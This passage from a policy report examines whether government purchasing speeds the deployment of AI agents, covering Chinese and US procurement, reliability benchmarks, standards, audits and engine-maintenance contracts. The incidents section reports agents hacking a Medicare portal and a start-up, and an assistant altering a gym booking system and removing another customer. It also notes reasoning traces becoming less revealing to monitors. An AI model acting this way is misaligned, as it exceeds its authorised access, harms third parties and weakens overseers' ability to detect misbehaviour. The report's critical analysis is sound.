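Private buyers had their own reason to follow the cities' lead, since certified buildings rent for about 3–5% more than comparable ones. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where a product brings few direct benefits, where government buys only a small share, or where the standard is already mature. The warning about mature standards doesn't apply to agents, whose standards are new. A bank that loses customers over mistakes benefits directly from a reliable agent, so it might well adopt a test that government offices had made common. Companies have less reason to adopt the test if their mistakes affect people who can't leave.

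The coordination result is probably the most useful one for buyers of agents. Sellers have little reason to pay for an outside audit that no customer asks for, and few people will train as auditors without customers. If many public bodies required the same test, auditors would have a steady income, and private buyers could hire them too. A shared requirement would spread a poor test just as widely. Simcoe and Toffel point out that a sharp cutoff can even lower quality, because some suppliers who would have gone further do just enough to pass.

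Public buyers therefore need a sound test of reliability before they all adopt one, and whether they can get one depends on how far testing for agents has developed. Until then, scoring bids on reliability would mostly reward sellers who write good bids. An agency could still ask for evidence it can check itself, such as an agent's results on the agency's own past claims.

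## Is state purchasing speeding up the deployment of AI agents now?

State purchasing is probably speeding up the deployment of AI agents in government offices, but the evidence is indirect. China's cabinet has set adoption targets and endorsed the purchase of agents, and the US government has made AI much quicker and cheaper for its agencies to order. Most of the published figures are budgets, contract ceilings and targets, which don't measure how many agents are in use. The best measurement of how state contracts affect AI companies comes from facial recognition in China, an older kind of AI.

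### Facial recognition in China

Chinese police forces buy software that recognises faces in street-camera footage, and the firms that supply it also develop versions for private customers such as shops. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether police contracts helped firms produce more of these commercial versions. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial recognition software and looked for them in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 14% of the firms won at least one contract.

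A police contract can bring a firm data as well as money. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A supplier can train its software on such images and then reuse it in a product for shops.

Firms that won contracts were older and better funded than firms that didn't, so comparing them would have been misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead compared winners with each other. They called a firm's first police contract data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared how much output changed after the contract for firms with each type. The two groups' output had moved in parallel before the contracts.

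Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count products. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer with only about 72% accuracy, but the results held when the researchers counted only its more confident classifications. The table shows how many more products firms had released three years after their first police contract, after adjusting for trends common to all the firms.

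| Intended customer | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The differences in the last column are the most reliable part of the table. They represent increases of 20% in commercial products and 52% in government products over what firms had produced before. Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as political connections, by looking only at firms whose first contract came from outside their home province. They concluded that the data mattered.

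However, the last column measures the effect of extra data, not of having the state as a customer. The effect of the contract itself is some part of the 5.8 commercial products that firms released even after a data-scarce contract. The comparison is weaker here because police forces may choose firms that are about to expand anyway. A count of products is also only a rough guide to deployment, since a registered product may have one customer or ten thousand.

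A benefits office's records could be just as valuable to a company that sells agents, because no private firm has millions of disability claims to learn from. State purchases can help agents spread in this way only if the contract lets the seller train on those records.

### Targets and orders in China

In August 2025 China's State Council (2025) set out AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through almost every part of the country's economy and government. Its adoption targets for new smart devices and agents are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

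China's 70% target for 2027 gives one percentage for devices and agents together, without specifying what it is a percentage of, so it does not necessarily require seven in ten organisations to have an agent. If the rate counted households with either a device or an agent, it would be 80% when 80 of 100 households owned a new smartphone and none used an agent. China could therefore reach 70% while agents remained rare.

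Local officials still have to show progress. Chongqing's AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and 80% in 2027. Cities made similar promises in the electric-vehicle programme and met about a quarter of their combined targets, so Chongqing's figures are better evidence of the pressure on its officials than of how many agents they will deploy. That pressure could still weaken the kind of caution that led German officials to buy mostly proven products.

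In April 2026, China's State Council included purchasing in a plan to expand the service sector to 100 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Trivium China's *Beijing nudges SOEs to adopt agentic AI* (2026) quotes a clause on supporting the procurement of large models and agent services. Caixin's *China Unveils AI-Driven Plan to Build $14 Trillion Service Sector by 2030* (2026) mentions only large models. The clause Trivium quotes doesn't name a buyer, but Trivium interprets it as a nudge to state-owned enterprises.

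If Trivium is right, official statistics will miss most of the effect, because China's Government Procurement Law doesn't cover state-owned enterprises. But these enterprises' purchases would be easier to evaluate than a ministry's. State-owned banks have private competitors that do the same work, so a researcher could compare how quickly each group adopted agents after April 2026.

The industry ministry appears to have gone further. *China to Boost Procurement of LLMs, AI Agents, and Token Services*, an unsigned and undated Daily News summary, describes a ministry plan to develop more than 3,000 AI service providers by the end of 2027. The plan reportedly encourages organisations to buy models and agents through first purchase and risk compensation, and offers vouchers for computing power. The summary is much weaker evidence than a State Council document, but if it is accurate, China has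 revived the first-purchase policy it abandoned in 2011, this time for AI agents.

Risk compensation usually means the state covers part of the loss if a newly bought product fails. This makes buyers more willing to go first, as intended, but it could also weaken the reason to test. In the earlier worked example, a seller that had to pay for all the harm from a bad failure did better by testing first. If a compensation fund paid for 40% of the harm, the seller would release early, because it would expect about $4.6 million from doing so and $4.4 million from waiting to test.

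The ministry could avoid this by compensating only buyers whose agent has passed an independent test. Daily News mentions risk management for data security and compliance, but no such test.

### The 2026 guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, its main planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The guidelines contain no quota for public bodies and no price preference for agents, so they are a weaker instruction to buy than the AI Plus target might suggest. They mention public tenders and competitions as ways to get companies to develop customised products, and call for pilot programmes in key industries. A tender for a customised product is closer to a research contract than to a subscription, so the buyer should see more of the agent before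 relying on it.

The agencies want "steady and prudent" deployment in 19 typical uses. Government uses include helping officials process applications, organising case files for courts and detecting threats to public safety. The guidelines also promote agents that run tenders, which could eventually help public bodies choose other agents.

The guidelines divide uses of agents into two tiers of oversight.

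| Where the agent works | Who sets the limits | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive sectors and key industries | The internet regulator and the sector's own regulator, which decide what uses to permit | Registration with the authorities, testing and product recalls |
| Lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work | Mainly companies, platforms and industry bodies | Self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation |

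An agent in a benefits office could fall into either tier. Geopolitechs expects regulators to treat agents that approve government applications as high-risk, but the guidelines place office work, such as drafting letters, in the lower tier. If the office gave a letter-drafting agent permission to stop payments after buying it, the office would need a rule that moved the agent to the higher tier.

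The guidelines also call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. The user must have the final say, and the agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. These rules are sensible for a person whose agent books train tickets, but in a benefits office the user is presumably the office, while the claimant bears the consequences. The user's right to overrule the agent helps a claimant only if the claimant can get the office to use it.

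These protections are mostly plans. The three agencies intend to develop standards, explore a system for evaluating agents' security and arrange third-party testing. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The official who presented the guidelines cited the 70% adoption target as part of the guidelines' background, so local officials have to meet the target and also be prudent. Only the adoption target has a deadline and a number they can use to show they have complied.

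The guidelines also call for industries to share data to help train and deploy agents in key uses. This could speed up deployment more than the tenders, because it would give agent companies an advantage like the one facial recognition firms got from police footage.

### What Chinese public bodies are ordering

CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, wrote in December 2025 that the country's government AI agents were moving from proof of concept to large-scale use. Its report with Peking University, *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), describes three ways an office can deploy an agent: use a standard software platform, connect the agent to its existing systems through a programming interface, or commission a custom service. The institute has an interest in the ministry's programme succeeding, so its claim about the trend needs to be backed by evidence of actual orders.

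Shanghai's procurement website lists tenders for AI agents and related software. *经侦信息综合应用（2026年升级改造）* is a tender to upgrade software for investigating economic crime, using several cooperating agents, with a budget of about 5 million yuan (roughly $730,000). In *智慧学习功能提升-AI基础能力及应用拓展服务采购项目*, the Shanghai government's procurement centre invited bids of up to 1.8 million yuan to supply agent services to Shanghai Open University, and admitted only small and medium-sized firms. Shanghai's Minhang district budgeted 18.5 million yuan for a platform on which its departments can use large models and develop applications, according to its data centre's tender, *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目*.

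These orders show that Chinese public bodies are paying for agents, including in law enforcement. But three tenders from one rich city can't show how common this is, and the largest is for a platform that departments may use for agents or for simple question-answering.

The orders also allow little time. The university's bids were due on 28 May 2026, and the supplier must finish the work and pass acceptance by 31 December. The economic-crime project is scheduled to take five months, including a one-month trial run. If investigators put 200 cases through the system in that month, they would have only about an 18% chance of encountering a fault that affects one case in a thousand. A trial this short can show whether the software works with the investigators' other systems, but not whether it is reliable in rare cases.

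### Faster ordering in the United States

The US government has mainly tried to make AI easier to order. In March and April 2025, executive orders told agencies to consolidate purchasing in GSA and to buy commercial products and services wherever practicable. GSA launched OneGov, its programme of government-wide deals, in April and signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These deals set the low opening prices described earlier and let agencies order a leading AI model without running their own competition or negotiating a price.

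OneGov removes two large obstacles to deployment, time and cost. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for internal approval. They said that at that pace, agencies were no longer buying innovation.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, but it could not add a requirement for the seller to test the product after the award. FEMA got AI sooner by giving up a testing condition. This is direct evidence of the trade-off that critics of early purchasing fear, but it comes from a single purchase of a tool that writes text.

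Defence has its own fast route for buying AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies to speed up its adoption of advanced AI. Each is worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may order much less. It used other transaction agreements, which generally fall outside the federal purchasing rules and can lead to production orders. These appeal to companies that don't want to set up special accounting systems for the government. GAO has warned that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency, so outsiders may find it hard to learn what the companies delivered.

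Buying quickly doesn't always speed up delivery. The Pentagon wanted new capabilities as soon as possible, so it first funded Maven, a system that analyses images to identify possible military targets, without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they couldn't hold the companies to weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't specify them. They are now adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts.

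Agencies sometimes get AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the seller offered a chatbot as an extra feature. A supplier of ordinary software could add an agent the same way, and a count of AI contracts would miss it. This may become one of the main ways agents enter government, since an office that already subscribes to the software has no new purchase to approve.

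American evidence on agents is still limited. GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions in depth, including chatbots, airport face-matching and a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims, but didn't describe any of them as an agent. Those contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025. The best figure for agents is still PYMNTS's report that more than half of federal agencies plan a pilot.

### Private demand

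The size of the private market is the strongest reason to doubt that governments are driving the deployment of agents. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, according to Stanford figures that GAO cites. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million under the four defence agreements, that would be about 0.3% of the corporate total. The $1.7 billion that Congress recently set aside for AI across the government is about 0.7%.

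Those percentages probably understate the government's weight as a customer. Investment is money that companies put into AI because they expect to sell it later, so a fair comparison would set government orders against other customers' orders. Even so, AI differs sharply from integrated circuits, which in their early years went mostly to the US government. Nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, which developed them for a market far larger than the state. Agents would exist and be improving quickly even if no government had ever ordered one.

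Chinese officials described a similar order of events when they introduced the May guidelines, saying that agents on phones, computers and cloud services had already emerged rapidly and were in use at scale.

Private demand matters less where the state is the only possible user. No company will deploy an agent to decide disability benefits or investigate economic crime unless a government hires it to, so almost all deployment in these fields depends on state purchasing. The useful question there is whether agencies buy earlier than they otherwise would.

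US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, before OneGov and the 2025 executive orders, so some of the growth since then would have happened anyway. To measure OneGov's effect, an evaluation would have to compare agencies that used it heavily with similar agencies that didn't, with 2024 usage as the baseline.

Slow procurement can also give agencies some accidental protection. While an agency spends two years awarding a contract, other customers use the product and find some of its faults. This works if the agency receives the version those customers tried. An agency with a subscription usually receives the seller's latest version, so it can wait two years and still be among the first to use a new model.

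### From purchase to use

A signed contract may lead to very little deployment. By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 acquisitions that GAO reviewed. One was a veterans' department tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department dropped it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The others were FEMA's tool for writing disaster plans and a system that assessed damage from aerial images. GAO chose its cases for variety, so three in 13 is not an estimate of how often government AI fails.

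Price can stop a purchase earlier. The Army refused one company's proposal to license AI targeting software for about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have cost it more than $500 million a year. A nominal price, by contrast, encourages agencies to sign up without much thought about who will use the product. GSA preferred to pay for usage instead of licences for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, because it expected that most employees would not use it extensively.

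Usage-based payment makes deployment easier to measure. Under a flat fee, an agency's accounts don't show whether it has ten users or ten thousand. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic also charge the government by usage, their invoices should show how much each agency uses their models, though not necessarily how much of that use comes from AI agents or what those agents have permission to do.

GSA is also testing several companies' models repeatedly before it awards multiyear USAi contracts. It uses the results to decide whether a new version is worth its higher price. One senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s and said that agencies should avoid committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. This approach is more cautious than the low prices might suggest, and it weakens the advantage of signing early, because a company that did so still has to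 do well on later tests.

GSA's terms for USAi limit what companies can do with employees' conversations. Chinese firms gained from police contracts through the data they got access to, so under these limits a similar contract should give an American seller less of a lead over its rivals. The seller also learns less about how its product behaves in government offices, unless officials report the faults themselves.

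Officials often don't write those faults down. FEMA's staff found that the damage-assessment system had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the company but kept no record for other FEMA teams that might use the same contract. The veterans' department kept no record of lessons from the suicide-prevention tool, although it was buying several other AI products for the same purpose. GAO reviewed acquisitions at four agencies, and none required its staff to collect such lessons systematically. All four agreed to change this, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, planned to do so by July 2026.

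## Is safety practice for AI agents falling behind deployment?

An agency that keeps no record of an agent's faults has to rely on others to find them. Researchers, standards bodies, outside auditors and the AI companies all do some of this work, but most of it still lags behind the use of agents. Agents have, however, improved in some ways that matter to a public office.

### How researchers measure reliability

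AI companies usually report the share of a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, that an agent completes. This figure doesn't show whether the agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of an office's claims. One always fails on claims with handwritten letters, so the office can send those to a clerk. The other fails on different claims each time, so the office can't tell in advance which ones need a clerk.

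In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this difference. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures. They then tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

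| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Whether the result, the steps and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, reworded the instructions | Accuracy after the change as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Whether its confidence matched its results |
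| Safety | Had a language model check each run against a set of rules | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious each breach was |

One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its results never vary.

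The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the agent is 90% confident, the squared gap for that task is 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but report safety separately. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a breach times its average severity, so an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of runs would still score 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would make the harm even harder to see.

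### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that across 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. The three companies' models had similar scores, so a buyer can't solve the problem by switching between them. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones, possibly because structured work makes consistent behaviour easier. Processing benefit claims is more like the airline tasks, which is mildly encouraging.

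Agents improved noticeably at judging their own confidence and following rules. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund; the equivalent in a benefits office would be a wrong payment.

Agents improved much less at doing the same thing twice, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Many agents handled tool failures well but did worse when the user reworded the request. A claimant who writes "they cut my hours" instead of "my income fell" could therefore get a different result.

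The slow rise in the overall score doesn't mean agents make as many mistakes as they used to. A model that always fails a task scores 1 on the consistency measure, while one that completes it four times in five scores 0.36, though any office would prefer the second model. Rabanser and colleagues made their measures independent of accuracy, so a buyer needs to check accuracy as well. Consistency still matters for its own sake in government, because two claimants in the same circumstances should get the same decision.

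These tests are too small to reveal rare failures. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, which left Rabanser and colleagues with 26. They ran each task five times, for a total of 130 runs, and even 130 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%. Removing the faulty tasks also made the agents look better at judging their own confidence, because the answer key had marked some correct answers wrong. Errors in the tests therefore caused some of the unreliability that earlier tests reported.

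### Where agents go wrong

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks to examine why agents fail. It sorts the failures into six groups: errors in using tools, plans that don't meet all their conditions, worse performance over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, security failures, and faults in the tests.

Several of these would cause trouble in a benefits office. When a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it, so an agent that needs the date of a medical examination might make one up.

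Agents also often fail to meet many conditions at once. In a test of planning multi-day trips, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, although it did far better on each condition separately. Stronger models reached about 10%, and combining them with software that formally checks each plan raised the figure to about 65%. An office could use similar software for clear-cut eligibility rules such as an income limit.

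The earlier fifty-step calculation assumed that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every step. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which agents got worse as the record of their own earlier steps grew, rereading files and repeating commands that had already failed. Web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer session. If an agent gets worse in the same way on long claims, the calculation was too optimistic.

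Many of these figures come from old models, though. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the best ones completed fewer than 10% of tasks that take a skilled person more than about four hours. It also found that the length of task they could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If that pace held, that length had grown about eightfold by December 2026, so a four-hour task is no longer a serious obstacle. But METR's measure only requires models to succeed half the time, and no benefits office could accept that rate.

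### Standards

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for agents. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST wants people to adopt agents widely "with confidence", according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, so the initiative promotes deployment as well as safety. NIST's cybersecurity centre also released a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do, the law firm Pillsbury reported. A standard for this would help an office find out which agent stopped a payment and who had authorised it.

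China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines on 1 July 2026 for people and organisations that use agents. They cover assessing, deploying, operating and retiring an agent, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The committee held a consultation from 31 March to 15 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Three months from consultation to publication is quick for a standards body, though it leaves outsiders little time to comment. The guidelines still came out about ten months after the State Council set its adoption targets for devices and agents.

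Chinese standards bodies are still developing security standards for AI agents. In the summer, TC260 consulted for two weeks on security requirements for how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that the authorities have also approved a project to write a mandatory national standard.

Work outside China and the US also focuses mainly on security. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, covers how to design, deploy and operate agents securely. In July, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a test with 55 measures in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, but it is still a draft. These documents will help an office control what an agent can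 access, but they will be less help in estimating how often it decides claims wrongly.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compared guidance on agents from the US, China, the EU and Singapore for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They found some of the clearest agreement on "least privilege", the principle that an agent should have only the access its current task requires, but no regulation enforces it yet. Developers have fewer established practices for testing agents before deployment than for designing them, and researchers are still developing methods for handling several agents at once.

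### Audits

An independent audit can reveal problems that a seller's own tests miss or that the seller would rather not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing the leading AI companies as of December 2025. Most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. They usually examined the model, and seldom the company's safety procedures or the controls around its products. Only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

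Assessments were also one-off. Companies often updated their systems without letting assessors check the new version, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits to reach the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues don't count audits, but such audits must be rare if the first ones took place only recently.

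Several of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they would benefit from more demand for them. But Bengio and colleagues, a broader group that includes people from AI companies and governments, also described auditing as "still immature" in July 2026. Assessments can still be useful. For example, government institutes in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them.

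Even a good audit of a company might not cover the agent an office uses. Two offices can build agents on the same audited model, and one may let its agent draft letters while the other lets its agent stop payments. Someone still has to test the second agent with the power to stop payments.

### Incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Officials said the agent had been doing a health research task (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, Health Tech World, 2026). The public learned of the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie, 2026).

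An OpenAI agent reached the open web during a test and hacked a start-up, according to Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. Testing is supposed to reveal such behaviour before it can hurt anyone, so the incident suggests the test was poorly contained.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not find or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). An agency that relies on a seller to report faults could wait just as long to learn of one, and by then the agent may have handled thousands of claims.

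Ordinary users have had problems too. A person in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the change, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The user got the booking, but the other customer was harmed. An agent that clears an office's backlog might similarly harm a claimant.

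In each of these incidents, either a developer was using or testing its own agent or a private customer was using one, so none of the agents was working for a government that had bought it. The incidents are therefore evidence that deployment has got ahead of safety practice, but not that state purchasing is the cause. Rabanser and colleagues mention a failure closer to government, a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, but that system answered questions rather than taking actions.

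Incident counts wouldn't give a failure rate, because they depend on what companies choose to publish, and a company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from reports that Anthropic released alongside its models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

OpenAI began reporting such cases more systematically on 16 September, when it released six under a voluntary framework, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events.

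Monitoring may also be getting harder. Developers can look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its Astra model. If that continues, a buyer's logs could become less useful as agents become more capable.

### Reasons for optimism

Agents are improving quickly, and some of the figures that make them look unreliable are already out of date. Albayaydh and colleagues report that success on a test of web tasks rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. People completed about 78% of the tasks, so agents were only about 16 percentage points behind. Agents have also broken rules less often in the airline tests, which is more relevant to safety and suggests that developers can improve an agent's conduct along with its abilities.

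Deployment also exposes faults that laboratories miss. The public learned something about agents from the gym case that it would not have learned from a benchmark score. However, learning from use depends on companies disclosing incidents promptly, and OpenAI took months to reveal several of its own.

Defenders of rapid deployment can also argue that most of what agents do is low-risk. I think this is plausible, but none of these studies counts agents' tasks by risk. The argument is strongest where a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because the programmer checks the code. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one. Human review is a stronger safeguard than limiting agents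 to tasks that sound harmless, such as booking a gym class.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods but need stronger incentives to use them. If so, part of the gap between safety practice and deployment comes from developers not using these methods, and buyers could help close that part by asking for them before signing a contract.

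### Comparing the two speeds

No dataset tracks the spread of agents and the spread of safety practice over the same period. Bengio and colleagues judge that deployment and revenue are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage risks, but they give a figure only for revenue, which rose by more than 400% in a year for the leading models. If the use of agents had grown as fast, the failure rate per task would have had to fall by 80% to keep the number of failures steady. Revenue is a rough measure of agent use, since it includes chatbots and changes with prices, and nobody has measured the failure rate across real deployments.

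The closest thing to a direct comparison of safety practice with deployment concerns older public-sector algorithms, such as systems that predict which children are at risk. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers had documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, though some may no longer be in use. Even if each audit or assessment had covered a different one of those 234 algorithms, more than nine in ten would have had no published audit or assessment.

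Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, which carries out audits, so they have an interest in the shortage they report. They also count only published work, and two of Eticas's own audits of national systems in Latin America were never published. They attribute the shortage mainly to money, because no major funder of AI in these regions makes its support conditional on an independent evaluation. Governments run these systems, so scrutiny clearly lags where the state is the user. Without a similar count for private companies, nobody can tell whether it lags more in government than in business.

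## Which purchasing conditions have made sellers deliver more reliable products?

Buyers in other industries have tried several conditions that a purchaser of AI agents could copy. The best evidence comes from how airlines pay for engine maintenance and from the safety features that the US government required in the cars it bought in the 1960s. There is less evidence on security certification, staged purchasing, liability, insurance, audits and advance purchases of vaccines.

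### Paying for hours of flight

Airlines have two main ways to pay an engine maker for maintenance. Under a time-and-materials contract, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so the maker earns more from an engine that often breaks down. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for measured results in use. For example, Rolls-Royce charges the airline for every hour its aircraft fly and includes repairs, so a breakdown costs Rolls-Royce money.

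*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) found that engines on performance-based contracts were 25–40% more reliable than those on time-and-materials contracts. The results fit two explanations: more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work at each visit.

In the raw figures, however, engines on hourly contracts were less reliable. An earlier version of the paper (2009) covers 763 Rolls-Royce engines belonging to 62 customers between 2002 and 2007. It measures reliability as the average number of flying hours between removals of an engine for maintenance or repair. Engines on hourly contracts averaged 3,369 hours and the others 3,712.

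But airlines chose their own contracts. An airline that expects a lot of engine trouble has the most to gain from making Rolls-Royce pay for it, just as drivers who expect breakdowns have more reason to buy an extended warranty. To account for this, the researchers estimated two equations together. The first uses the engine model and the size of an airline's fleet to predict which contract it will choose. The typical customer on an hourly contract had nine engines registered with Rolls-Royce, compared with two for the typical customer on the other contract. The second equation predicts the hours between engine removals, and allows for the possibility that other reasons for choosing an hourly contract also affected the engines.

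After this adjustment, an hourly contract added about 790 flying hours between removals, or 23% of the average. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 32 to 1,548 hours, allowing for similarities between engines with the same owner.

The adjustment also relies on fleet size having no other link to reliability, which may not be true. Big airlines might fly longer routes, for example, and engines that make fewer take-offs per flying hour probably last more hours between removals. The data come from one manufacturer and leave out engines that stayed on the wing for the whole five years. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. Guajardo and colleagues also had no prices, so they could not say whether the extra reliability was worth what airlines paid for it.

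#### Why this is harder with agents

An airline notices at once if an engine stops working, so Rolls-Royce can't collect its hourly fee for time that nobody flew. Paying for an AI agent's uptime would be less useful, because an agent can run all year without interruption while refusing people who qualify. Paying per processed claim has the same flaw, so a performance-based contract for an agent has to pay for correct decisions.

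Sellers can also improve their results by avoiding difficult cases. Guajardo and colleagues cite Shen (2003), who found that performance-based contracts gave non-profit providers of addiction treatment an incentive to select patients with less severe addictions. An agent could do the same by passing difficult claims to clerks. Passing a claim on is often best for the claimant, but the office should track how many claims the agent passes on and pay a lower rate for the easy ones that remain.

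*Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* (Bakshi, Kim and Savva, 2015) cites a 2004 GAO survey in which buyers were often willing to use performance-based contracts for mature technology but reluctant to use them for new technology, because no public data showed how reliable it was. Without such data, a buyer can't tell whether an hourly fee is a good price.

In Bakshi and colleagues' model, only the seller knows how reliable its product is. The terms it offers can signal reliability, because a promise of good performance costs more to keep if the product is unreliable. But a seller can also make up for an unreliable product by keeping more spares. If the buyer can't check the stock, the seller holds too many spares under a performance-based contract and too few under a conventional one. If the buyer can check, either contract lets a seller demonstrate reliability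 without holding too many or too few.

The staff a seller employs to correct an agent's decisions are the equivalent of spare engines. An agent with 50 people correcting its decisions may do very well in its first year and much worse after the seller cuts them to ten. The office should therefore ask how many people do this work and require notice of any change. Because the agent has no track record, the office can pay a flat fee for the first few months, measure the error rate itself, and then set the performance payments.

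### Safety standards for government cars

American carmakers in the early 1960s believed that safety did not sell. Ford had advertised safety features in 1956, and when its cars sold badly the industry stopped mentioning safety in its sales pitches, according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021). Congress did not yet regulate the design of private cars, but it could decide which cars the government bought.

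*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) specified. It gave GSA a year to publish its standards and carmakers another year and 90 days to comply. GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) took effect on 28 September 1966, in time for the 1967 models.

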